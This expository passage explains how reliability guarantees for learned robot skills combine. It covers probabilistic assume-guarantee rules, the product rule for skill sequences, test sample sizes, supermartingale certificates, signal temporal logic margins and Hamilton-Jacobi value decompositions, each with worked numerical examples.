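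The resulting policy may need both memory and randomness. Suppose a robot at a charger can stay there or leave through a one-way door to a parcel desk. It must have a positive probability of visiting the charger forever and a positive probability of visiting the desk forever. Without randomness, it either stays in every run or leaves in every run, so one of those probabilities is zero. A memoryless policy that leaves with a fixed positive probability at each step will eventually leave with probability one. The robot can meet both requirements by tossing a coin once and remembering the result.

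### Assumptions with probabilities

Conditional promises between components can also contain thresholds. In *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, which appeared in 2010, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues developed rules for combining such promises when both the assumptions and the guarantees concern safety properties. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, illustrate the approach with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

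- The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

Under the rule, the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. Each figure already accounts for the earlier failures, so multiplying 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would be wrong. For example, a receiver that picks up 87.5% of broadcasts receives 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7 of all messages.

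One of these promises fails if some policy for the component's surroundings meets the assumption's probability threshold but leaves the guarantee's probability below its own threshold. The flow method can search for such a policy in one component at a time, without building the combined system. Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied their rules to several large case studies, including some that conventional probabilistic verification could not handle.

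Engineers usually know a learned skill's probabilities only as ranges, and the rules then need more care. Mertens and colleagues prove that the rules still hold if the sets of possible distributions are convex and the uncertain probabilities may depend on the history. But they show that the rules do not carry over directly if components are combined with the common shortcut of multiplying the endpoints of the ranges.

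With the shortcut, a guarantee that holds for a component alone can fail in the combined model. Suppose two independent components each succeed with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The shortcut gives each of the four joint outcomes a range from 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.6² = 0.36. These ranges allow the two outcomes in which the first component succeeds to have probabilities 0.36 and 0.32, with 0.16 for each of the others. The first component would then succeed with probability 0.68, which is above its own maximum of 0.6.

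### The product rule for sequences

Suppose a first skill succeeds with probability at least p, and a second skill succeeds with probability at least q from *every* state in which the first can successfully stop. The probability that both succeed is then the sum, over all these stopping states s, of

P(first succeeds and stops in s) × P(second succeeds from s).

The second factor in each term is at least q, and the first factors add up to at least p, so the sequence succeeds with probability at least pq. The two skills need not fail independently for this to hold, because the second skill's guarantee applies wherever it starts.

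Twenty skills at 0.95 therefore give at least 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. This is better than the Fréchet bound of zero, but still too low for a robot. For ten skills to succeed with probability 0.95 overall, each needs about 0.995. Dividing the allowed failure probability equally among the skills gives almost the same answer, 0.05/10 = 0.005 per skill. This is because adding small failure probabilities gives nearly the same overall risk as multiplying the success probabilities.

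An average success rate does not satisfy the condition. Suppose a grasping skill always succeeds from nineteen of its twenty start positions and never from the twentieth. A tester who samples the positions evenly will measure a success rate of about 0.95. If the preceding skill always stops in the twentieth position, the sequence never succeeds. The trap that Ambadkar and colleagues place inside a robot's middle region is a start state of this kind.

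An average can still be useful if the start positions at the handover are distributed much as they were in the test. If the preceding skill makes no start position more than twice as likely as it was in the test, the failure rate can at most double, from 0.05 to 0.10. In the grasping example, the preceding skill makes one position twenty times as likely, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 1, which guarantees nothing.

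### Planning with success rates

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner based on the product rule. Each skill has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. For any two skills, either all of the first one's exit states must be entry states of the second, or none may be. This lets the planner treat each skill as a single action that succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails the task. If each skill's p is a true lower bound on its success probability from every entry state, the plan succeeds in the real environment at least as often as the planner predicts.

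In the main experiment, a robot had to cross a labyrinth with probability at least 0.95 without touching lava. The planner calculates how reliable each skill must be, trains the skills it needs and revises the plan if one falls short. It first chose a short, four-skill route through the lava rooms. One of these skills had to succeed with probability 0.97, but its success rate was only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. The planner then switched to a longer route with five skills, each with a threshold of 0.99. These thresholds were enough, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951.

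The planner can also reuse skills. Neary and colleagues arranged the same six rooms into four different labyrinths and gave them to the planner one after another. By the fourth labyrinth, it already had every skill it needed, and it predicted without taking a step there that its plan would meet the 0.95 threshold.

The theorem is sound, but it requires each skill's worst-case success rate. Neary and colleagues instead measured an average for each skill, using 300 runs that started in randomly chosen entry states. They acknowledge that these are rough estimates of the lower bound. The predictions closely matched the measured success of the whole system, which suggests that the skills were about equally reliable from all the entry states that mattered.

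### Sharing confidence between tests

Even for a fixed distribution of start states, 300 runs leave some uncertainty about the success rate. If 297 succeed, the estimate is 0.99, but a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about 0.974. If all 300 succeed, this lower bound rises to 0.99.

A test procedure with a 95% confidence level produces a false claim at most 5% of the time. If a plan depends on five such tests, the chance of at least one false claim could be as high as 25%. As with allowed risk, the engineer divides the 5% between the tests, giving each one 1%. If five skills then all succeed in 300 out of 300 runs, the engineer can claim a success probability of at least 0.985 for each. By the product rule, the plan succeeds with probability at least 0.926, with 95% confidence overall.

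To claim a success probability of at least 0.99 for each of the five skills, and therefore at least 0.95 for the plan, every skill has to pass 459 runs without a failure, or 2,295 runs in all. Testing the complete plan takes only 59 runs, all successful, to support the same 0.95 claim. But that result applies only to the plan tested, while the separate skill results can support other plans that use the same skills, provided the tests cover the start states.

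Testing every start state takes many runs. If each of the five skills has ten start states and the engineer tests each one separately, the 5% allowance for error has to be divided among fifty tests. Each test then needs 688 successful runs, or 34,400 altogether. If there are infinitely many start states, as in the version of the labyrinth where the robot rolls a ball, no finite set of tests covers them all without further assumptions about how the skill behaves between the tested states. An engineer who keeps retraining and retesting a skill until it passes also has to divide the allowance among the attempts, for example 0.5% for the first, 0.25% for the second and so on.

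### When a second attempt helps

A fallback can raise a success rate instead of lowering it. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p, and the fallback succeeds with probability r after the first has failed, the total is

p + (1 − p)r.

If a skill and its fallback each succeed with probability 0.95, the combination succeeds with probability 0.9975. This assumes that the robot notices when the first skill fails, and that the fallback succeeds with probability 0.95 from the states those failures leave the robot in. These states are often unusual, so the fallback's average success rate may be a poor estimate of its success rate there.

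Suppose a robot fails only because a door is locked on 5% of days. Retrying on the same day doesn't help, so the total probability of success stays at 0.95. If the robot instead fails because its wheels slipped, an immediate retry may well succeed. If half the failures come from a locked door and half from slips that a retry always overcomes, r is 0.5 and the total is 0.975.

A skill can be retried after some failures but not others. Suppose 2% of attempts end in a fall down the stairwell, which rules out a retry, and 3% run out of time. One retry after a timeout raises the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.9785. Unlimited retries can raise it only to 0.95/0.97, or about 0.979, because each attempt carries another risk of falling. If the whole task has a deadline, the first attempt may not leave enough time for a second.

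A fallback can protect a "never" guarantee only if it takes over while the robot can still avoid the hazard.

Choosing the better of two skills in advance, without a fallback, gives only the higher of their two success rates. If one random action leads to either of two acceptable goals, as in the counterexample to the Boolean Task Algebra, the robot may be certain to succeed without a fallback.

### "Never" with probability 0.95

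"Never" guarantees combine more easily than "eventually" guarantees when the skills keep the same controlled invariant set. That advantage comes from certainty as well as from safety, and a probabilistic "never" can lose it:

| | With certainty | With probability at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" | survives any switching between skills that keep the same invariant set | each switch may add up to 0.05 of risk |
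| "Eventually" | fails if the skills keep interrupting each other | can fail in the same way, and success rates multiply even without interruptions |

Risk also builds up within a single skill. If a robot has a 0.001 risk of an accident at every step, its probability of completing 1,000 steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Raising that probability to 0.95 requires cutting the risk to about 0.00005 per step. Since any constant risk eventually leads to an accident, a policy can keep a "never" guarantee of 0.95 forever only if the risk per step shrinks fast enough for the total over all steps to stay small.

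Suppose two wings of a hospital are joined by a wet corridor, where a robot falls with probability 0.05 on each crossing. One skill takes the robot to the east wing and patrols there forever, and the other does the same for the west wing. Each skill crosses the corridor at most once, so each avoids falling with probability at least 0.95 from either wing. If the robot keeps switching between the skills, it has to cross again each time. The probability that it is still upright after twenty crossings is 0.36, and if it switches forever, it is certain to fall.

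One remedy is to add the remaining risk allowance to the state, as with an energy budget. The first crossing uses up the whole 0.05, so a shield would then block the robot from re-entering the corridor.

Another remedy is to use the same risk function for all the skills. Let V be a function on the states that is never negative, equals 1 in the hazard, and has an average value at the next step no higher than its present value, whichever skill is active. Then the probability of ever entering the hazard is at most the value of V at the start, however the system switches between the skills. If each run is stopped when it enters the hazard, the average of V over all runs still never rises. Each stopped run contributes 1 to that average, so the probability of entering the hazard cannot exceed the starting value.

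This is the probabilistic counterpart of sharing an invariant set, and it correctly gives no guarantee for the two wings. Each skill may have to cross the corridor, so the value in each wing would have to be at least 0.05 plus 0.95 times the value in the other. Both conditions hold only if both values are at least 1.

### Certificates for learned skills

A *supermartingale*, a function whose average never rises, can serve as a certificate. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced a version for skills that must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. The function is at most 1 at every start state and at least λ in the unsafe region, where λ is greater than 1. At each step before the skill reaches the target, the function must also fall on average by at least a fixed amount, as long as it has not risen above λ. Because the function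 is never negative, it can't keep falling forever, so either the skill eventually reaches the target or the function climbs to λ. The function climbs to λ with probability at most 1/λ, so the skill succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses these certificates in CLAPS, a system that combines neural-network skills. The paper also improves the bound by using the fact that the certificate's value needs a minimum number of steps to reach λ, during which its average keeps shrinking. In the paper's example, the guarantee for λ = 100 rises from 0.99 to 0.9987. Such gains matter more in a long sequence of skills, where the remaining risks accumulate.

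Each certificate covers every state in a skill's start region, and each skill's target region is the next skill's start region. The condition for the product rule therefore holds without any assumption about averages. If the task offers several routes, CLAPS multiplies the guarantees along each route and keeps the highest product.

Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS on an agent that had to cross a nine-room building while random disturbances pushed it. The earlier method could not certify any policy for the whole journey. CLAPS found a route using three skills with certified success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gives an overall guarantee of 33.0%. Multiplying the certified probabilities for a longer route with five skills gives only about 20%.

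The 33% guarantee is far below 0.95, but it is a lower bound. None of the plotted runs of the three skills touched a wall, so the true success rate may be much higher. Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight and that the method sometimes finds no policy. It also requires a model of the system's dynamics, which is unavailable for many learned skills.

Žikelić and colleagues point out that statistical tests can't always replace such certificates, because a finite run may not reveal a failure when there is no deadline.

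For guarantees with probability one, ordinary reinforcement learning may already produce most of the certificate. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, break a temporal formula into requirements of the form "if A happens infinitely often, so does B". For each requirement, they reward a policy in B and in states from which it will never visit A or B again. If the policy satisfies the requirement with probability one, and the expected time to reach a rewarded state is bounded, its value function V yields the certificate

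W = 1/(1 − γ) − V,

where γ is the discount factor. W must fall on average by at least a fixed amount in states that are in A but not in B, and it must not rise on average in states outside both. In B it may rise by any amount.

Suppose a robot must keep visiting a charger. Each move towards the charger succeeds with probability 0.8, and the robot stays there once it arrives. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step at the charger, W is 0 at the charger, 1.22 one move away and 2.29 two moves away. From two moves away, the average value of W after the next step is 0.8 × 1.22 + 0.2 × 2.29 = 1.43, which is less than 2.29, as required.

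A formula may need several certificates, and Abate and colleagues check each one separately for the same policy. If all are valid, the policy satisfies the whole formula with probability one. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid where moves could slip sideways, using eight formulas and two policies for each. The certificates were valid for every policy that satisfied its formula with probability one and failed for every other policy, including one that succeeded with probability 0.83. A separate model checker confirmed the probabilities.

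The theorems also cover infinite state spaces, but the experiments used a grid small enough to compute the value functions exactly. Abate and colleagues leave neural-network approximations of the value functions to future work. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) extends certificates to probabilities below one by using a function that bounds the chance of ever leaving a chosen region. Below probability one, checking the requirements separately weakens the combined guarantee. If two certificates each prove that the same policy meets a requirement with probability at least 0.95, together they prove only that it meets both with probability at least 0.90, unless something is known about how the failures overlap.

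## Margins of satisfaction in signal temporal logic

A success rate measures how often a skill succeeds, but not how narrowly. Two robots may both avoid a shelf, one by a millimetre and the other by half a metre, but a small push could make the first one hit it. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) can express this difference. Ferrere (2019) describes STL as a formalism for real-time requirements on the safety and performance of cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software.

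Unlike linear temporal logic, STL uses inequalities about measured quantities as its basic conditions, such as "the shelf is at least 0.3 metres away". Its temporal operators can also carry time limits, as in F[0,30] goal, which means "at the goal within 30 seconds".

Robustness, the number that measures the margin, came from work on a closely related logic. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) compare two signals that must rise above 10 within two time units whenever they fall below −10. Both signals satisfy this requirement, so a true-or-false verdict treats them as equally good, but one satisfies it so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail.

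### Computing a margin

Each basic condition has a score, which is at least zero when the condition holds. The other rules, in the form that Sharpless and colleagues use, build the robustness of a formula from the scores of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| ¬a | minus the robustness of a |
| a ∧ b | the lower of the two |
| a ∨ b | the higher of the two |
| G a | the lowest robustness of a from now on |
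| F a | the highest robustness of a from now on |
| a U b | the best result over all times t of taking the lower of b's robustness at t and a's lowest robustness up to t |

In this version of "until", a must still hold at the moment when b does.

Suppose a robot has to keep a safe distance from a shelf and get within 0.3 metres of a charger. The shelf score is the distance to the shelf minus the safe distance. The charger score is 0.3 minus the distance to the charger. One run of five steps has these scores, in metres:

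| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Charger | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

"Always clear of the shelf" has a margin of 0.5, the lowest number in its row. "Eventually at the charger" has a margin of 0.2, the highest in its row. The conjunction of the two has a margin of 0.2, and their disjunction has a margin of 0.5. If the robot had to reach the charger by step 2, the margin would be −0.2, because the robot was 0.2 metres short at the deadline.

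As noted earlier, margins always combine exactly in this way on a single run.

### A buffer between skills

Fainekos and Pappas define the true margin of a successful run as its distance from the nearest run that violates the formula. The distance between two runs is the largest gap between them at any moment. If the basic scores measure distance, as they do for the shelf and the charger, the margin computed from the rules in the table is never larger than the true margin. A robot whose planned run has a computed margin of 0.2 metres therefore still succeeds if it stays less than 0.2 metres from the plan throughout.

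The rules can understate the margin of a disjunction. For example, every height satisfies "above 0 metres or below 1 metre", so no disturbance can make it false. But at 0.5 metres, the rules give a margin of only 0.5.

A margin can absorb errors that another skill causes. Suppose the run in the table, which has a margin of 0.2 metres, follows a skill that can stop up to 0.15 metres from the run's planned starting point. If feedback keeps the robot within 0.15 metres of the planned run throughout, it still completes the task with at least 0.05 metres to spare. But if the error doubles, the robot may end up 0.3 metres off course, and the margin no longer guarantees success. The engineer therefore needs a bound on how errors grow as well as a margin.

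Delays also reduce the margin. A robot that drives at 1 metre per second and runs 0.3 seconds late can be 0.3 metres from its planned position, even if it follows the planned path perfectly.

Fainekos and Pappas also use margins to cover the gaps between measurements. Suppose a sensor records the robot's position every 0.1 seconds and the robot moves at no more than 1 metre per second. At any moment, the robot is within 0.05 metres of a recorded position. If the recorded positions are always at least 0.2 metres clear of the shelf, the robot is at least 0.15 metres clear at all times.

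A signal whose robustness margin is exactly zero may either satisfy or violate the formula. For example, a positive signal that decays towards zero but never reaches it violates "eventually zero or below", yet its margin is zero because it gets arbitrarily close to zero.

### The best margin for two tasks

The rules apply to one run at a time. An engineer combining skills usually knows something different, the value function of each task, which gives the best margin that any plan can achieve from each state. Suppose a robot can take one of three routes through a warehouse and must keep clear of both a shelf and a cable:

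| Route | Margin from the shelf | Margin from the cable | Margin for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The best margin is 0.5 for the shelf and 0.4 for the cable, but no route achieves the lower of these, 0.4, from both. The best joint margin is 0.2, on a route that is best for neither task.

In general, writing V[a] for the best value of a,

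V[a ∧ b] ≤ min(V[a], V[b]).

This holds because no plan's margin can exceed V[a] for a or V[b] for b. The two sides are equal only if a single plan achieves a margin of at least the right-hand side for both tasks. At the one-way fork, with scores of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the right-hand side is 1 and the true value is −1. The minimum can therefore make an impossible task look easy.

For a disjunction, as noted earlier, the maximum is exact if a single agent controls a deterministic system:

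V[a ∨ b] = max(V[a], V[b]).

This equality can fail when there is an opponent, as in the lift example. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, which we can picture as a boat on a line. The boat starts at −2. Its motor can push it to the right, and a current can push it either way, each at up to 1 unit per hour. The boat succeeds if it is between −1 and 1 at some time in the next four hours, or below 1 at the end.

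The current can always push left, which keeps the boat from ever reaching −1, or always push right, which carries it to at least 2 by the end. It can therefore prevent either kind of success, but not both at once, because a boat that ends at 1 or above must have passed through the region between −1 and 1. If the scores measure the distance to the edge of each region, each part of the disjunction has a value of −1, and the whole disjunction has a value of 1.

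Taking the maximum is overcautious here, since it indicates failure where success is certain. Taking the minimum for a conjunction is more dangerous because it can certify a task that no policy can complete.

### Exact rules for two objectives

The value of a conjunction can be computed exactly from simpler values, as long as one task is defined to account for the other. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two pairs of objectives in deterministic systems.

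The first pair is "eventually r and always q". The method first computes V[G q], the best safety margin the robot can keep from each state onwards. It then replaces the goal score r with

r̃ = min(r, V[G q]),

and solves the ordinary task of reaching this new goal while keeping q. The new goal score is high only where the robot has reached the goal and can stay safe afterwards.

Suppose a robot must reach a loading bay and always keep clear of a crane. Bay A has a goal score of 1, but the crane will pass so close that the best future safety margin from there is −0.3. Bay B has a goal score of 0.6 and a future safety margin of 0.4. Each bay's new score is the smaller of its two numbers, −0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so the robot should go to bay B. If it can stay at least 0.4 metres clear on the way, its joint margin is 0.4. If it could also keep a margin of 0.8 by never approaching either bay,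 the separate values would be 1 for reaching a bay and 0.8 for avoiding the crane. Their minimum, 0.8, is twice the true joint value.

For the other pair, "eventually r₁ and eventually r₂", the robot again has to reach one goal while the other is still achievable, so the new goal score is

r̃ = max{min(r₁, V[F r₂]), min(r₂, V[F r₁])}.

A policy that achieves these values may need memory. In one example, a robot can reach a target only by crossing a minor hazard, and should cross it only if it has not already visited the target. The robot cannot make that decision from its current position alone. Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state: the best goal score so far and the worst safety score so far (or, if there are two goals, the best score so far for each). They prove that remembering more cannot improve the result.

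The DOHJ-PPO algorithm trains networks for the separate values and the combined value at the same time. It starts the training runs for the separate tasks from states that the combined policy visits. Otherwise, the avoidance network might learn to stay safe only in some region far from the goal, and its values would be unreliable where they are needed for the combined policy.

In 1,000 test runs on a hopping robot, an F-16 aircraft, a running robot and a navigation task, DOHJ-PPO came first or second on every task against ten other methods. Most of the other methods often achieved one of the two objectives, but few achieved both as the systems became more complex. The F-16 results illustrate why the modified goal is needed, since the aircraft had to enter a target airspace without crashing afterwards.

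The theorems assume that each action has only one possible outcome, so the experiments also tested the running robot with random disturbances. With up to moderate noise, DOHJ-PPO's peak success rate on the reach-and-avoid task was 8% to 22% above that of the next-best method. At the highest noise level, all the methods did equally badly. With two goals, its lead was over 30% at every noise level but one, where it was over 15%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they are better evidence of what the method can achieve than of what it usually achieves.

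### Sequences and many goals

For a sequence, the order of events matters as well as the margins. Suppose a robot should visit a and then b, but visits b first:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a | −2 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Score for b | −1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

"Eventually a" has a margin of 0.3 and "eventually b" has a margin of 0.4, so their conjunction has a margin of 0.3. But the sequence F (a ∧ F b) has a margin of −0.5, because the robot never returns to b after reaching a. Calculating the sequence's margin requires the scores at each step, not just the two separate margins.

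Even when skills run in the right order, one that maximises its own margin can reduce the margin of the whole sequence. Suppose the first skill can stop at the centre of a, with a margin of 0.5, or near the edge, with a margin of 0.3. The best margin for b is then 0.1 from the centre and 0.3 from near the edge. The sequence's margin is the smaller of its two skills' margins, so stopping near the edge raises it from 0.1 to 0.3. The first skill should therefore maximise min(a, V[F b]) instead of a.

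This formula is exact because "at a now" depends only on the present state. No plan can change the present score for a, so pursuing b cannot lower it. In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless and colleagues use this fact to handle larger formulas, rewriting them until every "and" that must be split joins a condition on the present state to a task for the future.

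One of the paper's rules is missing a restriction. The printed rule is that, for any formulas p and p′, replacing p′ with its best value leaves V[p U p′] unchanged. At the one-way fork, let p be "eventually x" and p′ be "eventually y". No run satisfies p U p′, because it would have to reach both cells. After the replacement, however, y counts as achievable at the fork even if the robot then turns towards x, so the formula appears to have a value of 1. The rule is correct if p depends only on the present state, as it does in the paper's main decompositions.

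The main result covers any number of "until" tasks together with a safety requirement. The robot has to reach any one of the goals, while respecting all the current constraints, in a state from which it can complete the remaining tasks. Applying this repeatedly requires one value function for each non-empty set of remaining goals, plus one for the safety requirement alone. N goals have 2ᴺ − 1 such sets, which is seven for three goals and 1,048,575 for twenty. If the order is fixed, N functions are enough, because the order determines which goals remain. For tasks that repeat forever, the values depend on one another in a loop, and the Reach-Avoid-Loop equation applies instead.

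VDPPO, the algorithm built on this result, uses one network for all the values and another for all the policies. Sharpless and colleagues tested it on a simple moving agent that had to visit targets without hitting buildings, with three training runs per method and 256 starting positions. They compared it with four other methods, including one that used the robustness of the whole formula as its reward and one that added an automaton to the state. When the targets could be visited in any order, every method got worse as the number of targets grew, but VDPPO still performed best. When the order was fixed, VDPPO reliably reached up to 128 targets in a row.

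In another experiment, with real robots, a drone and a four-legged robot had to herd three "sheep" drones through a narrow gap to a target area, keep them there and avoid collisions. The two robots learned a division of labour that nobody had programmed. The drone flew through the gap and collected the herd while the four-legged robot waited on the other side. As the herd came through, the four-legged robot moved out of the way and then blocked the sheep from spreading out.

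These experiments give strong evidence that the decomposition helps agents complete complex tasks, but less evidence about margins, because in most cases the basic scores recorded only whether a condition held, not by how much. Sharpless and colleagues warn that graded scores can produce unintended behaviour, such as reaching a target and then moving far from it to gain more clearance. As with other values, a policy also needs some way to avoid postponing the goal.

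### When something works against the robot

Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) prove in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* that the two-objective rules also hold against an opponent in continuous time with a deadline. With a single agent, a simpler rule also holds, and the value of visiting two goals is the higher of the values for the two possible orders. This simpler rule does not hold against an opponent. Suppose the opponent is a current that will carry a boat past both goals but can do so in either order. The boat is sure to visit both goals, but it cannot guarantee either order. The exact rule works because it leaves the order open until the boat reaches a goal.

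One application of the reach-and-avoid rule is a model of drug dosing in which a drug must build up enough total exposure in the blood without ever reaching a toxic concentration in the kidneys. The opponent represents uncertainty about how fast the body moves and eliminates the drug. A controller that ignores toxicity once treatment has succeeded could fail, because drug left in the blood keeps flowing into the kidneys. The modified goal therefore counts treatment as successful only if the kidneys can stay safe afterwards.

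Longer tasks require an extra condition. In *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert proved in August 2026 that the decomposition stays exact if the task "obey the current constraints until time s, then do the rest" never becomes easier as s gets later. The condition holds for visiting several goals in any order before a deadline under one fixed constraint, and for visiting goals in a fixed order if the constraints never become stricter after a goal.

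Their counterexample has a constraint that applies only after the first goal. Suppose a boat without a motor starts at position 0, and a current can move it either way at up to 1 unit per hour:

- The boat can check in between hours 1 and 2 if it is below position 1.5, or between hours 3 and 4 if it is below 2.75.
- After checking in, it must stay above 1.5 between hours 2 and 3.
- Between hours 4 and 5, it finishes wherever it is.

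One of the two check-ins always works. If the boat stays above 1.5 between hours 2 and 3, the early one is valid. Otherwise, the boat is still below 2.75 just after hour 3 and can use the late one. But at the early check-in, the current could still push the boat into the forbidden region, so the decomposition gives that check-in a negative value. If the current then pushes steadily to the right, the boat also misses the late one. The decomposition marks the task as a failure even though it always succeeds, because it must evaluate each check-in before the later current is known.

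Their proof shows that the decomposed value never exceeds the true value, even without the extra condition, so a positive result is still a valid guarantee.

### Leaking corners

Computing a value function on a grid becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With 21 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional drone model needs about 86 million points. Engineers therefore split a system into smaller subsystems, compute a value for each, and take the minimum or maximum. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, by He, Mariappan and colleagues, studies the states where the result is wrong, called *leaking corners*.

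In their main example, a robot moves in a plane at up to 1 metre per second. Suppose it has to enter a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. One subsystem handles horizontal movement and the other vertical, and each assumes that it can use the robot's full speed. Moving at full speed in both directions at once would require about 1.41 metres per second.

Suppose the robot is at (1.15, 1.15) with 0.2 seconds left. Each subsystem can lower its own coordinate to 0.95, so combining their values gives a margin of 0.05 metres. But the robot's best move is diagonal, which lowers each coordinate by only 0.141, so it misses the square by about 0.009 metres.

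Leaking corners are the states where the inequality for conjunctions is strict. They arise when the robot must reach a region that satisfies several conditions at once, or must avoid several hazards, because both tasks are conjunctions. The combined value is too high in these states, so a controller that relies on it may attempt something impossible.

He and colleagues computed the square example on a grid of 10,201 points. After one time step of 0.02 seconds, 200 points had wrong values, and after ten steps 1,344 did, with errors of up to 0.074. For the six-dimensional drone, 3.89 million points had wrong values after a single step.

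The remedy looks for states where the two subsystems have similar values, because the two tasks are about equally hard there and both need the robot's full effort. Where one task is much harder, the robot can put its full effort into that task and still have slack in the easier one. The method recomputes the full value at the states it finds, then continues to neighbouring states until the values stop changing. In the ten-step test, the initial search found 1,001 leaking corners and the spreading step found the rest. No errors above the tolerance of 0.001 remained, and the computation took about half as long as solving the full problem directly.

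### Averages, smooth minima and units

Random outcomes make margins harder to combine. Suppose a policy has two equally likely outcomes. In one, its margins for tasks a and b are 3 and −1, and in the other they are −1 and 3. The average margin is 1 for each task, but the robot fails one of them every time. The margin for "a and b" is therefore always −1, while the margin for "a or b" is always 3. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that their exact equations become inequalities once they involve averages.

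A positive average margin doesn't imply a high success rate either. In this example, each task succeeds only half the time. An engineer can instead set a probability threshold, such as "a margin of at least 0.2 with probability at least 0.95". The rules for combining thresholds then apply.

Averaging over time within one run can also hide a violation. If a robot's clearances are 0.9, 0.6, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 metres, their average is 0.6, but the robot came too close at the third step. Averages are attractive because they are easier to optimise. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) use an averaged form of robustness in a controller that plans ahead. If the specification has no disjunctions, the planning problem becomes a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. They report that the resulting runs satisfy the specification robustly, but a high average alone would not establish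 this.

Another option is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, as in the merged barrier functions. The exact minimum depends only on the worst step, so a learning algorithm receives no signal about the others. A common approximation for k numbers is

softmin = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₖ)),

where a higher β makes it more accurate. The sum is between one and k times its largest term, which gives the same error bound as before: at most ln(k)/β below the true minimum, and never above it.

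For margins of 0.5 and 0.2 with β = 10, the approximation gives 0.195 instead of the true minimum, 0.2. "Always" over 100 steps takes the minimum of 100 numbers, so the error can reach ln(100)/10, or about 0.46, which is enough to make a safe run appear unsafe. Raising β to 100 reduces the maximum error to 0.046.

The corresponding approximation for "eventually" can overstate the margin by the same amount. If a robot stays 0.1 metres short of its goal for 100 steps, the approximation with β = 10 gives a margin of 0.36, although the robot never arrives. A sound check must subtract the largest possible error from the approximate margin or use the exact maximum.

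Units also affect which run looks best. Suppose one run has a clearance of 0.2 metres and finishes with 15 percentage points of battery above the required level. Another has a clearance of 0.3 metres and 5 points to spare. If the engineer measures clearance in metres, each run's lower number is its clearance, 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the second run looks better. In centimetres, the clearances become 20 and 30, so the lower numbers are the battery margins of 15 and 5, and the first run looks better.

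Changing the units never changes whether a run succeeds, because each score keeps its sign. To make the margins comparable in size, the engineer can divide each one by the largest disturbance expected in that quantity. If this is 0.1 metres for clearance and 10 points for the battery, the first run scores min(2, 1.5) = 1.5 and the second min(3, 0.5) = 0.5. Only the first run can absorb the largest expected disturbance in both quantities.
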